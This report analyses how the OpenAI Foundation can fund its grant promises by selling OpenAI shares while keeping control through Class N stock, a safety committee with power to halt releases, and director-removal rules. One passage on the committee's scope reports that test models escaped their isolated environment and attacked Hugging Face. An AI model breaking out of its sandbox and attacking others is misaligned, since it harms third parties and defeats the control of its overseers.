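# Spending an AI Foundation's Wealth While Keeping Control of the Company: The OpenAI Foundation and Its Shares

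## What the OpenAI Foundation owns and what it has promised to spend

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. Nearly all of the charity's wealth is in that company's shares. At the end of 2025 the Foundation valued its holdings at about $167 billion, and it has promised to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and on making society more resilient to AI. The people and institutions it funds need cash, and the most obvious way to raise it is to sell shares. But shares usually carry votes, so a charity that sells them may also give up control over the company. The OpenAI Foundation's control extends to whether the company may release a new AI model.

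### Shares, votes and the basic problem

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it normally gives its holder both an economic interest and a vote. The economic interest is a right to part of the company's value, which the holder can collect through dividends, by selling the share, or from whatever remains if the company closes. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Whoever can choose most of the directors therefore has final control over the company.

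A charity has no shareholders, nobody may take its profits, and its board must use its assets for the charitable purpose in its founding documents. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI consists of a charity and a PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

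Spending a charity's wealth may conflict with keeping control of a company. Suppose a charity owns 60 of a company's 100 shares, each worth $1 billion and carrying one vote. Its majority lets it pick the board, but it has no cash. To fund $5 billion of grants, it sells five shares, which leaves it with 55 votes. If it sells five more for a second round of grants, it has 50 votes, and the other shareholders can block anything it proposes. If it then sells one more share, they can outvote it. The charity has now given away $11 billion and still has $49 billion, more than four-fifths of its original wealth, but it has lost control of the company.

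A rising share price slows the loss of votes. At $2 billion a share, the charity would give up two and a half votes instead of five to fund the same $5 billion of grants. But as long as its wealth is in voting shares, it loses some votes with every grant it funds by selling them.

The OpenAI Foundation's position differs from this case. It held 26% of the company's shares in October 2025, which would not have been a majority under a rule of one share, one vote. It appoints every director of the company, and can replace them at any time, through special rights that no other shareholder has. Those rights come with Class N stock, which the Foundation holds separately from its ordinary shares. How much control it would give up by selling ordinary shares depends on which powers come with each class of stock.

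### From nonprofit to recapitalization

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shares to offer investors, and training large AI models is expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise the money. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Any value beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board governed both organizations.

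In late 2023 that board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days. OpenAI then began to explore new structures, some of which would have weakened or ended the nonprofit's control, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Nonprofit leaders, labour advocates and civil-rights groups formed a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, which grew to more than 60 organisations. They wanted the wealth the charity had built up to stay in public service. The attorneys general of California and Delaware talked with OpenAI for nearly a year before approving the final plan with conditions.

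OpenAI completed that plan, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit kept control and took the name OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, and its investors exchanged their old claims for conventional stock, which rises and falls in proportion to the company's value. The Foundation received a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

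This was a large practical change for a charity that wants to make grants. The old claim would have paid the nonprofit only after investors had reached their caps, which might never have happened. Ordinary shares have value today, and the nonprofit could, at least in principle, sell them. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

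### The stake and the warrant

On top of its 26%, the Foundation received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later under set conditions. OpenAI describes the terms only in outline. The Foundation receives shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold by October 2040, when the 15-year warrant ends. The higher the price is above that level, the more shares it receives. Until then, the warrant does not change the other shareholders' percentages.

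OpenAI's outline doesn't give the number of shares or the formula, but it fits a common arrangement in which the holder pays no cash and takes its gain in stock. For example, if a warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $10 and the shares trade at $15 on the last day, the holder gains $5 on each, or $500 in all, which buys 33 shares at $15. At $20, the gain is $1,000, which buys 50 shares. At $40, it is $3,000, which buys 75. In general, a warrant over *n* shares with a set price *K* yields *n* × (*S* − *K*) / *S* shares when the final price is *S*.

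A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The October 2025 figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion ($130 billion divided by 26%), so if it issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040 for the warrant to pay anything. The warrant keeps part of the capped-profit design, since it too gives the charity an extra portion only if the business becomes enormously valuable.

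The most recent public figures come from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained. On 31 December 2025, the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares, made up of about $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

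The $26.8 billion is very probably the value of the warrant. EconoTimes calls it only "rights to OpenAI shares", but IT之家 describes the $167 billion as equity and warrants together, and the October 2025 warrant is the only right to further shares that OpenAI mentions in its own account of the structure. The warrant pays nothing before 2040, and perhaps nothing then, but it can still be worth this much now because it carries a chance of a very large gain. The Foundation can't exercise it to pay for grants this decade, so the relevant figure for those grants is the $140.2 billion.

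Even that number is an estimate, because the company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange and their value is based on what private investors have recently agreed to pay. The company's valuation has also risen a lot since the filing date. It stood at $852 billion when OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The Foundation's stake has almost certainly gained value too, though by less than the rise in valuation suggests if the company has sold new shares to others since then.

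Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. If the company's value halved from its level at the end of 2025, the Foundation would lose about $70 billion, nearly three times its largest spending promise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Eyes on OpenAI coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would mean selling shares even if the Foundation had no grants to pay for.

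Taylor argues the opposite, that the more the company succeeds, the more the stake is worth and the more the Foundation can give. If the share price rose tenfold by 2040, shares sold for $25 billion today would have been worth $250 billion. This is a good argument for waiting in some fields, but a weaker one for AI resilience, where much of a grant's value depends on it arriving before the dangers it addresses.

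### Promises and grants

The Foundation has made two promises to spend specific sums. Taylor announced the larger, a $25 billion commitment, on the day of the recapitalization. It covers health, starting with open scientific datasets and funding for scientists, and "technical solutions to AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect banks, hospitals and power grids from attacks over the internet. He gave no deadline for spending the money, and OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline in January 2026. The law sets no deadline either, because the Foundation is a public charity and has no minimum payout.

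The smaller promise does have a date. On 24 March 2026 Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. The $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion, so adding the two promises together would count some money twice.

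The $1 billion promise equals about 0.7% of the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025, and the Foundation could raise that much by selling shares without much changing its position. The $25 billion promise equals nearly 18%. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need at least 25 years to fulfil the larger promise, so it will have to either give much faster than it does now or let the commitment run past 2050.

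In 2024, the last full year before the recapitalization, the foundation had one employee and made $7.6 million in grants, according to its tax return (OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*). It listed no investments, although it already controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world. It ended the year with total assets of $14.7 million, including $14,088,973 in cash. Twelve months later, it reported holdings more than 11,000 times as large, nearly all of them on paper.

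In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Almost all of this must have come from a single round in December, which awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups through the Foundation's People-First AI Fund. Bloomberg, in *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), called the round OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date and a small fraction of the $130 billion stake. The year's giving came to about three cents for every $100 of equity in the tax filing. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a large Californian grant maker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board OpenAI itself had convened had already recommended a significant increase in the nonprofit's resources.

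Howard's criticism is fair as a description of 2025, but the difficulty of selling shares explains only part of the low figure. The Foundation had received its stake only two months before the year ended, and it had very few staff to give the money away. In March 2026 Taylor was still announcing the hires who would run the main programmes, along with a chief financial officer, and the board was still looking for an executive director.

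Giving rose steeply after that. IT之家 reports that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars of it. The Foundation had therefore reached the March target about four months early in commitments, but not in money paid out.

Public announcements account for only part of the total. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in September 2026 for open scientific datasets, including data to help AI models predict how the body absorbs a drug. In October the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in the second round of its community fund, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists the recipients. Another $9.5 million completed the fund's first round, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.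 These grants come to roughly $185 million. The rest presumably went to other programmes, such as the one on Alzheimer's disease that the Foundation launched in April, or to grants it has not yet announced.

The source of the cash is less clear. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and made about $41 million in grants that year, so it must have obtained about $27 million more, unless it counted grants that it had promised but not yet paid. The several hundred million dollars in payments in 2026 far exceed any cash it held before the recapitalization. Taylor announced the $1 billion without explaining how the Foundation would fund it, and neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 identifies a source for the payments. The Foundation may have sold shares, borrowed, or received money from donors or from the company. Selling shares would have reduced its ordinary votes. A gift from the company would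 have avoided that, but would have made the Foundation financially dependent on the business it is supposed to oversee.

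## Control rights that do not depend on the number of shares owned

If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares but kept its Class N stock, it could still choose the company's whole board, block a change of mission or a sale of the company, and stop the release of a model. The known terms of these rights do not require it to own a minimum number of ordinary shares. Most of the rights do require it to keep the Class N stock, which the Foundation's board is free to give up.

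Three documents from October 2025 contain these rights. The first is the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that every Delaware corporation files with the state. The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained a copy and published it through his newsletter, Obsolete. The second is a memorandum of understanding between the Foundation and the California Attorney General (2025). The third is a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general, whose main conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

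How easily a right can be removed depends on the document that contains it. Courts can undo a corporate act that violates the certificate of incorporation. A contract between the Foundation and the company is weaker, because the two can usually rewrite it whenever they agree, and nearly all the same people sit on both boards. A promise to an attorney general gives an outsider the power to sue, even when the Foundation doesn't want to.

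### Appointing and removing directors

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that, under Article IV of the certificate, the Foundation has a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one Class N share. The number of votes the Class N stock carries depends on how many votes the other shares carry. If all the other voting shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class N stock carries more than 10 billion. If the company then issues shares with another 5 billion votes, the Class N stock carries more than 15 billion. Selling ordinary shares therefore does not affect the Foundation's majority.

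There may be only one Class N share. Donovan reports that the certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares, and a single special share would explain the last digit.

The company's certificate of incorporation sets out several classes of stock with different voting rights. OpenAI's statement that all equity holders "now own the same type of traditional stock" concerns only the economic interest in the shares.

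Both attorneys general call the Foundation's power to appoint directors its "sole" power. Holding a majority of the votes is slightly different from having sole power, since other shareholders may still vote, but under normal voting rules whoever has the majority fills every seat. The Foundation's board can also remove the company's directors without calling a shareholder vote. Other shareholders can also remove a director by vote, but the Foundation chooses the replacement.

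The Foundation's power over the chief executive is less direct. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman directly. Now the company has its own board, so the Foundation would have to persuade or replace the company's directors before they could dismiss him. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the Foundation to have the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, because an extra step matters when events move fast. That step adds little delay while the two boards have nearly the same members, but it would add more if they had fewer members in common.

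### Decisions that need the Foundation's approval

As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the California memorandum requires the company to obtain its written approval before it does any of the following:

- amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
- amend any provision of Article III of the certificate, which contains the mission;
- agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", or sell material assets of the company and its subsidiaries;
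- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create other stock that votes in director elections, with an exception for some uses of a class called Class B;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that would disproportionately harm the holder of the Class N stock.

"Deemed Liquidation Event" is a standard term in the certificates of incorporation of companies with venture investors. It usually means a merger or sale that passes control to new owners. Investors are then paid as if the company had closed. The Foundation can therefore stop a takeover even if every other shareholder wants one.

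Article III contains both the statement of the mission and the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so the company needs the Foundation's approval to change the mission or weaken that rule.

Under the Class B exception, the company can issue Class B stock for an acquisition without asking the Foundation. This exception makes sense only if Class B shares carry some vote in director elections, but the new shares could not change the result because the Foundation has a majority however many other votes exist.

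The last item on the list applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". A merger can replace a company's certificate with a new one, so without those words the company might get rid of the Class N rights by merging with a shell company. The word "disproportionately" limits the Foundation's protection, since it excludes changes that would burden every class of stock equally.

All six rights are vetoes, so the Foundation can't use them to order the company to do anything. On its face, the list leaves out borrowing, budgets, product prices, government contracts and the issue of shares that carry no vote for directors. The Foundation can influence those decisions only through the directors it appoints, unless a decision raises a safety issue. Even so, Fried and Reiter think the vetoes may give the Foundation's directors substantial leverage, whether or not they also sit on the company's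 board.

Investors might go to court if a charity with no ordinary shares blocked a profitable sale. Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder that uses blocking rights can owe duties to the company and its investors. Fried and Reiter expect those duties to constrain the Foundation very little, and their reasons do not depend on the size of its stake. The certificate puts the mission ahead of profit on safety and security. On other matters, no statute or court decision sets how much weight a PBC's directors must give to profit, the public benefit or the people the company affects. A director's decision meets the legal standard if the director is informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgement would approve it.

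The right to sue over that balance does depend on the number of shares owned. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders with at least 2% of its shares can sue. If the Foundation held only Class N stock, it would almost certainly fall below 2%. It would lose little, because it could still replace the directors and so would have less need to sue them.

### The safety committee and the mission-only rule

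The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) whose authority does not come from shares. On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's board passed a resolution giving the committee oversight of safety and security in developing and deploying models. The resolution was enough when the same board ran the whole business. After the recapitalization the company had a separate board, so the memorandum required a contract between the Foundation and the company. The contract must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, consistent with earlier practice.

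The committee can require the company to reduce a risk before it proceeds, or halt a release altogether, even if the model has met the company's published risk thresholds for release. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information that its directors regularly get. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice.

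The certificate also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and they are not liable for following this rule. This departs sharply from the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance different interests. The rule applies to every director, regardless of who appointed them or how many shares the Foundation owns.

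The memorandum gives the SSC's contract less protection than the Class N rights. The Foundation must send the contract and any material amendment to the California Attorney General "promptly", which could mean after both sides have signed. It must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's contract for free staff and services from the company can't end without the Foundation's written consent, but there is no equivalent term for the SSC's contract. However, the Foundation agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so removing that power would break its agreement with California.

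### What "safety and security" covers

Both the approval right and the mission-only rule apply to "safety and security", but OpenAI has never published how it interprets the phrase. The attorneys general clarify it in part by saying that the mission-only rule covers all actions and decisions that the SSC's members take in that role. This is somewhat circular, because the rule applies to any question the committee takes up, but the attorneys general don't list which questions the committee may take up.

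The 2024 resolution concerns "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. On a narrow reading of that wording, the SSC checks how the company tests, secures and releases its models, but has no say over what the company sells or to whom. Fried and Reiter expect a broader role, arguing that safety and security issues are probably part of many AI projects, which could give the committee a veto over a wide range of the company's decisions.

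The campaign group Not For Private Gain, whose members include lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, opposed the restructuring but welcomed these powers. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes them as apparently broad, but either under-defined or defined in documents that OpenAI keeps private. The group regretted that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. By September 2026 OpenAI had still not published the resolution or the contract, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon contract is a good test of the definition because a sale to the military is a commercial decision that may also affect how dangerous a model is in use.

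Tests inside the company raise a similar question. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because the harm came before any release. The 2024 resolution mentions model development as well as deployment, which suggests that the SSC's oversight extends to such tests. The contract determines whether the company needs the committee's approval before running one.

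### The attorneys general and the 21-day notice

Delaware's attorney general has authority over the Foundation because it is a Delaware nonprofit, and California's has authority because the Foundation operates and holds charitable assets in California. They supervise charities but have no general power over public benefit corporations, so they can influence the company mainly through the Foundation. Not For Private Gain explains that the attorneys general could, in principle, go to court if the Foundation's directors appointed or kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Foundation's duties to its mission would be the same if it owned no ordinary shares.

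The California agreement is a contract between the state and the Foundation, and the company is not a party to it. The Superior Court in San Francisco decides disputes. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. But a future attorney general could agree with the Foundation to end it, so this protection depends partly on whom Californians elect to that office.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

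- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission in the certificate;
- an amendment to the certificate that would remove its sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce the rights of the Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Delaware has a matching requirement for all of these except the move.

The three-week notice gives the attorneys general time to respond but no veto. To stop the Foundation from giving up these control rights, they have to persuade it or ask a court to intervene. Three weeks is short for that, since Delaware's review of the recapitalization took more than a year. But the period does not begin until the notice includes all the material facts, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement is valuable mainly because it prohibits the Foundation from giving up these rights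 before telling the attorneys general.

The notice requirement has gaps. A sale of material assets needs the Foundation's approval, but it requires notice only if it also changes who controls the company. Repealing the mission-only rule might not count as a change to the mission, and so might not require notice, although it would violate a different paragraph of the memorandum. The memorandum also doesn't limit the Foundation's sales of its ordinary shares or require notice of them.

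The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The memorandum with the attorneys general also requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. The certificate lacks this commitment, and Not For Private Gain argues that the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were included there.

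### Giving up the Class N stock

Nobody can take the Class N rights from the Foundation without its approval, but its board can surrender them. Under the memorandum, the board decides whether to relinquish the stock, "if ever". Relinquishing it would affect some rights differently from others.

| Right | Where it is set out | Who could change it | If the Foundation gives up its Class N stock |
|---|---|---|---|
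| Appointing and removing directors | Certificate and state agreements | The company, with the Foundation's approval | Ends |
| Approving the six kinds of decision | Certificate and state agreements | The company, with the Foundation's approval | Ends |
| Mission-only rule | Certificate and state agreements | The company, with the Foundation's approval | Remains, but the Foundation can no longer block its repeal |
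| SSC's approval right and power to halt releases | Contract, Foundation board resolution and state agreements | The Foundation and the company together | Unclear |

The memorandum does not make the SSC's powers conditional on Class N stock, so they might continue without it. But the 2024 resolution gives the committee oversight of the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates". If the Foundation no longer appointed the company's directors, the company could argue that it was no longer a controlled affiliate. The contract might prevent that argument, or it might contain a condition of its own. The problem would not arise if the Foundation sold only its ordinary shares, because it would still control the company's board.

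Giving up the stock would also weaken the attorneys general's oversight of the company. OpenAI's original plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general could then not have used their authority over charities to oversee it.

Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, judged the clauses that stop others from getting around the Foundation's rights to be about as robust as one could reasonably hope for. He worried that the Foundation could surrender the stock, and asked what would happen if Altman wanted it to. The Foundation's board would have to justify the surrender as serving the mission, because its directors owe their duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public. It would probably also have to give the 21-day notice. Surrendering a share does not amend the certificate, so notice would be required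 only if the surrender counts as a change of control, which the memorandum does not define. It would be hard to argue that losing the power to choose the company's whole board is not a change of control.

### Whether a sale or a listing ends the rights

Special voting shares often come with an expiry clause. For example, a company's certificate may convert founders' extra-vote shares into ordinary shares once the founders' holding falls below a set percentage, or after a number of years. A clause like this in OpenAI's certificate would make the Foundation's control depend largely on the number of shares it owns. With a percentage threshold, the Foundation could sell ordinary shares for years without losing control, then lose it when one more sale took its holding below the threshold.

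The certificate probably has no clause that makes the Foundation's control depend on a minimum number of ordinary shares or on whether the company is listed on a stock market. The California memorandum mentions neither, and sets only one condition for control, that the Foundation hold Class N stock. Fried and Reiter, who cite the certificate article by article, report the same condition and say that one share is enough. Not For Private Gain also cites the certificate in detail and mentions no threshold, though its members had strong reason to publicise one. However, none of these sources describes the terms for converting or transferring Class N stock, so such a clause remains possible.

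A listing could change the rights even if the current certificate has no expiry clause. Companies usually adopt a new certificate when they go public, partly because their preferred shares normally turn into common shares then. The memorandum does not require the Foundation's approval for the listing itself, but it does require approval if the new certificate would disproportionately harm the Class N stock, or if the company sells the public new shares that vote for directors. The company therefore couldn't use a listing to remove the Foundation's control without its consent, but the Foundation's board could agree to weaker rights if investors or banks asked for them.

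No amendment to the certificate was known by September 2026. That month, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but a company must describe the rights of its shares in a public prospectus before it can sell them on an exchange, so investors should learn what happens to the Class N stock before trading begins.

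## Votes the Foundation loses when it sells or is diluted

If the Foundation sold $25 billion of ordinary shares at the price investors paid in November 2026, its share of the vote would fall by about two percentage points. It doesn't need those votes to appoint directors, because its Class N stock gives it that power. It would use them mainly to protect a director whom other shareholders wanted to remove. The company's fundraising in March 2026 probably reduced the Foundation's share of the vote by more than this sale would, and it gave the Foundation no money for grants.

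### How shareholders can remove a director

Article V of the company's certificate lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation chooses the replacements.

The company had nine directors in September 2026, so the other shareholders could remove at most three in a year. Suppose five of the nine support an expensive delay to a model, and investors remove three of those five in January. The remaining directors oppose the delay by four to two until the Foundation fills the empty seats. Once it appoints three people who support the delay, the majority is five to four again, and investors can't remove anyone else until the following January. Investors could repeat the removals every year, but the Foundation would choose all the replacements.

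Without the annual limit, investors could cancel the Foundation's power to appoint directors by removing each one they disliked right after the appointment. Not For Private Gain thinks the removal vote still weakens the Foundation, because investors could use it against directors they consider too focused on the mission. The vote could influence directors even if nobody ever called one, because a director who wants to keep the seat has a reason not to anger two-thirds of the shareholders. Repeated removals could also make good candidates hard to find.

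Shareholders can remove people only from the company's board, not from the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A committee member who sits on both boards would keep the Foundation seat after investors removed them from the company's board. They could still vote to halt a release and help choose their own replacement.

### Which votes count

The effect of a share sale depends on which classes of stock vote on removing a director, which Not For Private Gain doesn't specify. If Class N stock had the same majority in removal votes as it has in director elections, the other holders could never reach two-thirds, and the Foundation could block every removal even if it owned no ordinary shares.

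That reading is unlikely, because the annual limit on removals by other shareholders would have no purpose if they could never remove anyone. Not For Private Gain also treats the Foundation's 26% of the ordinary shares as the obstacle investors would have to overcome, which makes sense only if ordinary shares decide the vote.

A second uncertainty is whether investors need two-thirds of all votes or two-thirds of the votes cast. Delaware's default rule for removing directors counts all shares entitled to vote in director elections, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. OpenAI's certificate probably also counts all those shares, but sets a higher threshold.

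Suppose the Foundation holds 22% of the votes and opposes a removal, and holders of only 80% of the other shares vote. Those holders cast about 62% of all votes, so if the threshold applies to all votes, they fail even when they are unanimous. If it applies only to votes cast, they need about 90% of their own votes to succeed. Low turnout helps the Foundation under either rule, so a stock market listing might help it too, since small shareholders often don't vote.

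The Foundation's share of the votes may also be larger than its share of the company's value, for two reasons. First, the certificate authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares as well as the common shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, and some classes may carry no vote on directors. Second, some ownership figures include employees' options, which carry no votes until their holders turn them into shares. The calculations below assume that every share except the Class N stock carries one vote, and that every shareholder votes.

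### How much support investors need

Let *s* be the Foundation's fraction of the votes. If it opposes a removal, the other holders have 1 − *s* of the votes and must find two-thirds of the total among themselves. The fraction of their own votes that they need is

(2/3) / (1 − *s*).

If the Foundation holds 26%, as it did in October 2025, removing a director without its support takes about 90% of the other holders' votes (0.667 / 0.74). The Foundation could therefore block the removal if holders of slightly more than 7.3% of all votes joined it. If the Foundation held no shares, removal would take 67% of the other holders' votes.

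The Foundation would need more than a third of the votes to block a removal on its own. It did not have that many even in October 2025, so it has no veto over removals to lose by selling shares. Selling can only increase the number of votes it needs from other shareholders.

### Dilution in 2026

A holder's percentage falls when the company issues new shares to others, even if the holder sells nothing. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a "pre-money" valuation (the company's value before the new cash) of $730 billion. The round grew to $122 billion in March, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new cash.

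The new investors paid $122 billion for 14.3% of a company worth $852 billion, leaving the earlier holders with 85.7%. If the round diluted them all equally, the Foundation's share of the votes fell by about 3.7 points, from 26% to 22.3% (26% × 0.857). Not For Private Gain makes the same calculation and values the stake at about $190 billion. The Foundation's 26% was also worth about $190 billion before the round, when the company was valued at $730 billion. The stake kept its value because the company received cash equal in value to the new shares.

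The Foundation holds 22.3% only if the company has issued new shares for the whole $122 billion, which it may not have done yet. Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank* reports that Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion on milestones such as a stock market listing or technical progress. If the company issues the shares for that $35 billion only when Amazon pays, the Foundation had about 23.2% after the March round and will fall to 22.3% later.

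OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion after the February announcement, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI raises $110B, locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI capacity*. A stake of exactly $180 billion would be 21.1% of $852 billion, so OpenAI's figure is consistent with a 22.3% stake or a slightly smaller one. The company may have diluted the Foundation before the round began, for example by issuing shares to employees between October and February.

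The company raised money again in November at a higher price. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sought up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion. The first part brought in $11 billion, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). By 12 November the total was $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). New shares worth $15 billion would cut the Foundation's holding from 22.3% to 22.0%, worth about $275 billion. Even raising the full $30 billion at this price would leave it with 21.7%.

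The Foundation has some say over this dilution, because its memorandum with the California Attorney General lets it veto new shares that carry a vote in director elections, apart from some Class B stock. So either the Foundation approved the March issue, the exception covered it, or the new shares carry no vote for directors. If they carry no such vote, they probably carry no vote on removing directors either, and the Foundation may still have 26% of the removal vote. The Foundation could refuse to approve voting shares in future rounds, though the company might then have to sell non-voting shares at a lower price.

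Acquisitions can dilute the Foundation without its approval. If the company bought a $50 billion business with new Class B shares at the November price, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.0% to about 21.2%.

A proposal to give shares to the US government could have a larger effect. OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the government a 5% stake, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't clarified whether its own share would come from new stock or from existing holders. New stock would dilute every holder and take the Foundation from 22.0% to 20.9%. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, it would fall to 17.0%, and the other investors would lose nothing. At the November price, the shares it gave up would be worth about $62.5 billion, two and a half times the $25 billion it has promised to spend, and none of that would go to grants.

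### Selling $25 billion of shares

The share of the votes lost in a sale equals the amount raised divided by the value of the company. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the $25 billion of shares needed to fulfil the Foundation's whole promise carried 5% of the votes. At $852 billion they carried 2.9%, and at $1.25 trillion they carry 2%. The March round therefore reduced the Foundation's share of the votes by more than selling those $25 billion of shares at the same price would have.

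| Foundation's position | Its share of the votes | Share of other holders' votes needed to remove a director | Allied votes the Foundation needs to reach one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26.0% | 90% | 7.3 points |
| After the March 2026 round | 22.3% | 86% | 11.1 points |
| After the March round and a $25 billion sale at $852 billion | 19.3% | 83% | 14.0 points |
| After $15 billion of the November round | 22.0% | 85% | 11.3 points |
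| After the November funding and a $25 billion sale at $1.25 trillion | 20.0% | 83% | 13.3 points |
| After selling every ordinary share | 0% | 67% | 33.3 points |

These figures assume that the Foundation could sell at the latest price, but a buyer might demand a discount for such a large block of unlisted shares. At 20% below the November price, the Foundation would have to sell 2.5% of the company to raise $25 billion, and would keep about 19.5%. Selling $1 billion of shares a year at the November price, roughly what it promised to spend in its first year of large grants, would reduce its stake by only 0.08 percentage points a year.

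Microsoft's stake makes a removal harder than the table suggests. Microsoft held roughly 27% in October 2025, and the same dilution would have reduced that to about 23%. It may hold more, since Deutscher lists it among the investors in the March round. If Microsoft and the Foundation both oppose a removal, the other shareholders have about 55% of the votes, less than the two-thirds needed. After a $25 billion sale to other investors, they would have about 57% and would still need Microsoft's votes.

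The other investors would need Microsoft's votes unless the Foundation's holding fell below about 10.5%. To fall that far through sales alone, the Foundation would have to sell roughly $145 billion of shares at the November price, nearly six times what it has promised to spend. The need for Microsoft's votes gives the Foundation some protection, but Microsoft has a large financial interest in OpenAI's products and might well side with the other investors against a director who had delayed a profitable model.

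### Mergers and changes to the certificate

Shareholders also vote on mergers, most changes to the certificate, a sale of nearly all the company's assets, and closing the company. Under Delaware law, the board normally has to approve the proposal first. Holders of a majority of all the votes must then agree, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. Changes that harm one class of stock may also require a separate vote by that class.

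The Foundation's ordinary votes add little to its power to stop these proposals. With 22% of the votes, it would need allies holding another 28% to vote down a merger. But a merger also needs the approval of directors the Foundation has chosen and the Foundation's own consent as holder of the Class N stock, and selling ordinary shares affects neither.

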